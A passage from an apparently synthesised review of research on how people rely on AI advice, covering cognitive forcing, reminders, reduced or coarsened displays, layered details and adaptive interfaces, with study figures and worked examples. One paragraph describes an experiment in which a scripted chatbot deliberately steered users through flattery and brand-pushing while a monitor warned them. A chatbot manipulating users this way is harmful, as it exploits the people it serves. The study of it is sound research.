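Highlighting and the implicit answer both made people reject significantly more wrong advice. Both also made people follow less of the right advice, but not significantly. With the reminder, people rejected more wrong advice and followed more right advice. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.26 with plain advice, 0.70 with the reminder and 0.53 with the implicit answer. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

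The downside of forcing was clearer in the jar task. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people given the implicit answer ignored 43 percent of unhelpful advice, up from 15 percent with plain advice, but followed only 67 percent of helpful advice, down from 91 percent. Sensitivity hardly changed (0.30 with plain advice, 0.26 with the implicit answer), so these people were less willing to use advice but no better at judging it. Many may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got it in full. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful.

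It is surprising that a one-sentence reminder worked, and the result may not be reliable. Each person answered only two LSAT questions, and the reminder brought no comparable improvement in the jar task. Every group also had to commit to a first answer, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Because the experiment tested each intervention only in addition to this step, it doesn't show how the interventions would affect someone who reads a chatbot's answer straight away.

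A second experiment also supports the lighter intervention. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a scripted chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example with flattery or by pushing a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. People with no protection went along with the steering 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who were warned as it happened. A third group got the same warnings but also had to write a reply, and their rate was not detectably lower than the unprotected group's.

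The researchers suggest that writing a reply used up attention people needed for the chatbot's message, but they did not measure workload. With 30 people per group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. Whenever people's choices were steered in this experiment, they should have resisted, so it doesn't show how much good advice the warnings would have led them to reject. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which cognitive forcing did not protect people from a biased AI when they made decisions about mental health emergencies.

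The content of the interruption may matter more than how burdensome it is. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before they could judge the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both.

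The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase workload. Combining them with the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People found the what-if questions more helpful, though, so choosing prompts by user ratings would have favoured the less effective one.

One reading is that looking for assumptions leads people to the parts of a plan that are likely to be wrong, such as where it treats a five-year-old review like a new one. A what-if question can be interesting to answer without revealing a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues describe the difference as one of thinking skills, with analysing an argument more useful here than testing a hypothesis.

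### Would people keep using it?

These experiments are a poor guide to months of daily use because they were too short for anyone to get thoroughly used to an interruption. The carbohydrate task took 15 minutes on average, and half of the participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* finished in under ten. The researchers behind the reminder sentence doubt that it would keep working, because users may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. They expect it to suit new or occasional users better. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people assign to language models, cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output.

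Paid participants also have little reason to leave, whereas an annoyed customer can open another chatbot. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users of consumer applications typically abandon systems that demand effort, even when it would improve their decisions. He thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to tolerate it.

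Riva's view is plausible, since a doctor has more to lose from a wrong answer than someone planning dinner, and the maze experiment with bonuses showed that people check more when more is at stake. But it is an opinion with little direct evidence behind it. The article adds that high-stakes jobs may attract people who enjoy thinking, who gained most from forcing. In the carbohydrate experiment, however, those were the people who liked forcing less than ordinary explanations. Doctors put up with hard stops in prescribing software, but they can't switch systems when one annoys them, so their continued use doesn't show that they find the interruptions acceptable.

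Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the earlier example, software reads 100 X-rays, marks 40 of its diagnoses as doubtful, and makes 16 of its 19 errors among those 40. A 30-second delay on every X-ray would add 50 minutes, while delaying only the doubtful ones would add 20 minutes and still cover all but three of the errors.

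## When does showing less under high workload harm trust calibration?

Showing less harms trust calibration when the removed information was helping busy users tell right advice from wrong. If the information only made them more willing to agree, or if they had no time to use it, removing it saves time without making them worse at judging individual cases. Very few experiments have tested this directly.

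The people with the least time to read an explanation are also the least likely to catch an AI's error on their own. An emergency doctor with two minutes for a chest X-ray hardly has time to read the AI's 150-word paragraph, and has no time for a second look at the X-ray either. If the software has mistaken heart failure for pneumonia, something on the screen may be the doctor's only clue.

The argument for showing less is that reading explanations takes time from the patient, and hurried people may get little from them except reassurance. Some hospitals filter out useless drug alerts for similar reasons.

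Showing less can remove cues that the system has made a mistake. In the unmanned-vehicle experiments, a missing rain symbol could reveal a mistake, but the sparse display showed only a recommendation that looked like any other. Users may also lose track of the situation, which matters when they have to take over. Van de Merwe and colleagues report some evidence that operators steered unmanned aircraft away from hazards sooner when the display showed more.

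A display that changes with the workload also takes attention. The user has to notice what is on the screen, and a blank space could mean that nothing is wrong or that the software has hidden the warning. In the first of two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, sparse and full displays alternated unpredictably, and the fuller one did not improve students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. The researchers suspect that the switching kept students from settling on a way to use the extra detail. In the second experiment, each display had its own block of 50 missions, and by the last block students with the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong. But the researchers had also removed a preview of each mission, so the switching may not explain why the two experiments had different results.

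### A test for each item

Whether a designer can safely remove an item depends on whether it is diagnostic. A diagnostic item raises users' sensitivity (d′) instead of only persuading them to agree more. The table gives invented figures for a rationale that a hospital is thinking of removing.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rationale | 90% | 70% | 0.76 |
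| Without it, if it only persuaded | 80% | 54% | 0.74 |
| Without it, if it was diagnostic | 85% | 80% | 0.19 |

In the second row, doctors tell right advice from wrong as well as before, and they catch more errors. In the third row, they have lost most of their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

A removal can pass this test and still do harm. In the second row, if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy falls from 84 to about 77 percent because doctors now reject more correct advice. They trust the AI too little overall, even though they judge individual cases as well as before. Telling them how accurate the AI is would be a better remedy than restoring a rationale that also makes wrong advice more convincing.

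The test has to measure what users do, because they can ignore even very informative material. The vehicle software in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments gave wrong advice on 10 of every 50 missions, and each time the fuller display contained a visible mistake, such as a missing symbol. The display also contained a mistake on about 4 of the 40 missions with right advice. If students compared the display with the map and found a mistake, there was therefore about a 71 percent chance that the advice was wrong (10 of 14). If they found none, the advice was right. Yet students with this display rejected no more of the wrong advice than students with the sparse one.

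Whether an explanation helps can also depend on the workload. In Haduong and Smith's experiment with hotel reviews, a 30-second limit removed most of the benefit of written rationales. A hospital that tested written rationales on a quiet morning might keep using them on a busy night shift, when they no longer help.

The test needs many cases with known outcomes. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, collecting 100 pieces of wrong advice per display takes 1,000 cases with the item and 1,000 without it, and even that sample can reveal only large differences.

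### Thermal images from a robot

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested a display that included evidence people could examine for themselves. The analysis covers 196 people recruited online, who searched simulated buildings for gunmen as fast as they could. Before entering a building, they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and a robot that was right 70 percent of the time recommended which armour to wear.

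Each person completed one mission of 15 buildings with each display:

- The robot's report and recommendation alone.
- The same with a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected.
- The same with the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

People made the best decisions with the images and the worst with the recommendation alone, but they also took longest to answer with the images.

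Under the game's rules, someone who always followed the robot would spend 8 seconds per building on average, and someone who always knew the truth would spend 5. The images could therefore save the first person at most 3 seconds per building, and studying them for longer than that would take more time than it saved. If a wrong choice caused a death instead of a 20-second delay, a much longer look would be worthwhile.

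Akash and colleagues conclude that the images helped people calibrate their trust. In most situations, people who had been agreeing with the robot were most likely to stop when they could see the images. But the researchers inferred trust from agreement and did not ask anyone about it. In their model, people in the "high trust" state agree 98 percent of the time, so "high trust" means little more than agreeing. They also inferred workload from response times.

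The better decisions also don't clearly show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Following a recommendation of light armour added 9 seconds on average, because the robot was wrong 30 percent of the time, while heavy armour always added 7. People could therefore improve their score by distrusting every recommendation of light armour, without learning anything from the images. Separate figures for right and wrong advice would show whether people did this, but the researchers' score combines the two.

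### Showing a score in fewer levels

A designer can also keep an item but show it less precisely. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) studied software that shows loan specialists only whether an applicant's score is above or below a cut-off, not the exact score from 0 to 100.

In their model, someone who combined the AI's score perfectly with their own impression would do best seeing the exact score. Hiding part of it can help only people who use it badly, for instance by giving their own impression too much weight. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60 percent chance of repaying, and a loan officer with mild doubts refuses the loan because 60 sounds weak. If the officer sees only that the score is "above 50", it could be 60 or 95, so it sounds stronger and the officer is more likely to approve.

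The best single cut-off is roughly where someone who knew only the score would switch from refusing applicants to approving them. This is 50 if wrongly refusing and wrongly approving are equally bad. The result depends on two assumptions: a slightly different cut-off would not much change who follows the message, and the people who follow it have fairly typical impressions of the applicants.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications with known outcomes, ten with each display, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

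| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

People made the best decisions with the cut-off at 50, and spent about 3 seconds less per application than with the exact score. The other cut-offs did no better than having no AI, so showing less does not by itself improve decisions.

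This is good evidence that a simpler display can improve decisions, but weak evidence about calibration. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so their best strategy was to follow it every time. That would have made them right 82 percent of the time. By the formula for blind agreement, they would have gained the same 4 points by following 87 percent of its recommendations instead of 81 percent, without getting any better at spotting its errors.

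A doctor who has examined the patient, by contrast, may know something the AI doesn't. Fairly weak evidence of heart failure should be enough to override an AI diagnosis of pneumonia with 51 percent confidence, but not one with 99 percent. If the AI shows the same message in both cases, the doctor can't tell whether the evidence is strong enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the AI doesn't.

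Other work also suggests caution about showing less. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that grouping an AI's predictions gave online fact-checkers no benefit over showing the predictions in full. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows mathematically that in the decisions where information is most valuable, biased reasoning is hardest to correct by choosing what to show.

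### Ten minutes for 100 cases

The practical question is often how best to use a fixed amount of reading time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor has 100 cases, the AI is wrong about 10 of them, and the doctor has 600 seconds to read anything the screen shows besides the AI's answers. A confidence figure takes 3 seconds to read and a rationale takes 15. Of the 10 errors, 6 are among the 20 cases where the AI is least certain, and 8 are among the 40 where it is least certain.

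| Plan | Seconds | Errors shown with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Figure and rationale on every case | 1,800 | 10 |
| Figure on every case, rationale on the 20 least certain | 600 | 6 |
| No figure, rationale on 40 cases chosen at random | 600 | 4 |
| No figure, rationale on the 40 least certain | 600 | 8 |

Showing everything takes three times as long as the doctor has. Showing the figure on every case and the rationale on only the 20 least certain cases takes exactly the time available, and the rationales cover more errors than they would if those 20 cases were chosen at random. This advantage would disappear if the 20 least certain cases contained only 4 of the errors.

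The last plan covers the most errors because software can use confidence to choose cases without making anyone read it. However, the doctor can't weigh the confidence figure against what they know about the patient. A compromise is to replace the figure with a mark on cases that deserve a closer look. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, reaches a similar conclusion for reviews that are costly to open. In Yang's model, the best advice focuses on when a review becomes worthwhile, not on fine differences in the score.

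All of this assumes that the rationale helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes answers more persuasive, it does the most harm in the 20 least certain cases, where 6 answers are wrong, compared with 4 of the other 80. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which showed evidence for both sides in doubtful cases, avoided that problem but did not make people more accurate.

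The plan with 20 rationales also misses four confident errors, which appear with a high confidence figure and no rationale. The figure may discourage the doctor from checking them. The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If the software were so overconfident that its errors were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, the 20 least certain cases would contain only 2 errors. The doctor would then do better to ignore the figure and read rationales for 40 randomly chosen cases.

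Checking a few confident cases would help a little. If the doctor used 5 of the 20 rationales on randomly chosen confident cases, those 5 would include one of the four confident errors in about one batch in four (5 × 4 / 80 = 0.25). That is too rare to protect most patients, but over many batches it would show the hospital how often the software's confident answers are wrong.

### Detail on request

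Layered displays show the answer first and let users open the details. In principle, this suits people with different amounts of time, but it depends on whether they open the details when the advice is wrong.

Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to open the fuller display. Students opened it on only 41 percent of missions, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never opened it and 12 opened it every time. Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had the choice than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

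Students opened the details more often when a mission seemed hard, but the advice can also be wrong on missions that seem easy. Higher risk made no clear difference, as students opened the details on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones.

These students were not especially busy, since they had only one task and at least 24 seconds for each decision. A user with less time would probably open the details less often, but the experiments did not vary workload, so we can't tell how much less often. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier vehicle experiment in which people asked for the details on 68 percent of trials. These people decided faster than those who had to step through all of the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Showing details on request may therefore work well in place of a long compulsory explanation, but users may miss a problem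 if the only sign of it is in those details.

### Letting the software decide

Software could also adjust the display based on an estimate of the user's state. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that processing information uses up mental resources and weakens people's sense of control, until they give up on the AI. Under their theory, software should give information while people have mental resources to spare and withhold it once those resources are depleted.

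In their model, the sense of control grows or shrinks at the rate

rate = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²

where I is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5. The rate turns negative when I exceeds about 1.5. In simulations, an adaptive policy produced decisions with a quality score of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for always showing as much as possible and 4.1 for showing nothing.

These results come from simulated users. The researchers assumed that too much information lowers decision quality, so the simulations can't be evidence for it. They cite Buçinca and colleagues' carbohydrate experiment as support, but that experiment compared ways of interrupting people, not amounts of information. Their five predictions still need testing, including one that people shown a lot of information will disengage after about 25 minutes.

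Even if the predictions hold, designers can't use the theory to decide what to remove. Decision quality in the model depends on how much information people get, not on whether the advice is right, so a misleading rationale counts the same as decisive evidence. Under the theory, designers should also give more information as a deadline approaches, which would be risky with the kind of rationale that stopped helping people in the hotel-review experiment.

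Akash and colleagues built adaptive displays and tested them on 197 more people. Their software estimated each person's trust and workload from their agreement and response times, then chose a display for the next building. Decision quality and speed both fell between the results of always showing the images and never showing them. Designers could choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but no adaptive version led to better decisions than always showing the images. The software's model was trained on data from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it didn't account for any effect of changing the display.

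The two approaches can call for opposite responses to the same person. When Akash and colleagues' software prioritized good decisions, it showed the images to people who seemed to trust the robot very highly. Margondai and Mouloua would show less to someone whose resources are depleted. A tired doctor who has begun to accept every AI diagnosis fits both descriptions. More evidence will help if the doctor still looks at it, but otherwise it will only add clutter.

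Response time is a poor guide to whether a user is overloaded. A doctor may be slow because of overload, or because something on the X-ray doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis. Software that hid the evidence from every slow user would sometimes hide it from someone who was about to catch an error.

### Few experiments vary both

Akash and colleagues varied what people saw but not how busy they were, as did Dreyfuss and Hoong. Very few experiments have varied both and reported separately how people responded to right and wrong advice. Haduong and Smith did so in their hotel review experiment, but each participant saw very little wrong advice.

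Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* also varied both, and found that the fuller display helped overall but didn't offset the harm from having less time. In pooled results from six vehicle experiments, the fuller display helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. Hiding it from a hurried operator would therefore probably make the operator accept less right advice, without making them much worse at rejecting wrong advice. It might even slow the operator down, because the fuller display did part of the arithmetic.
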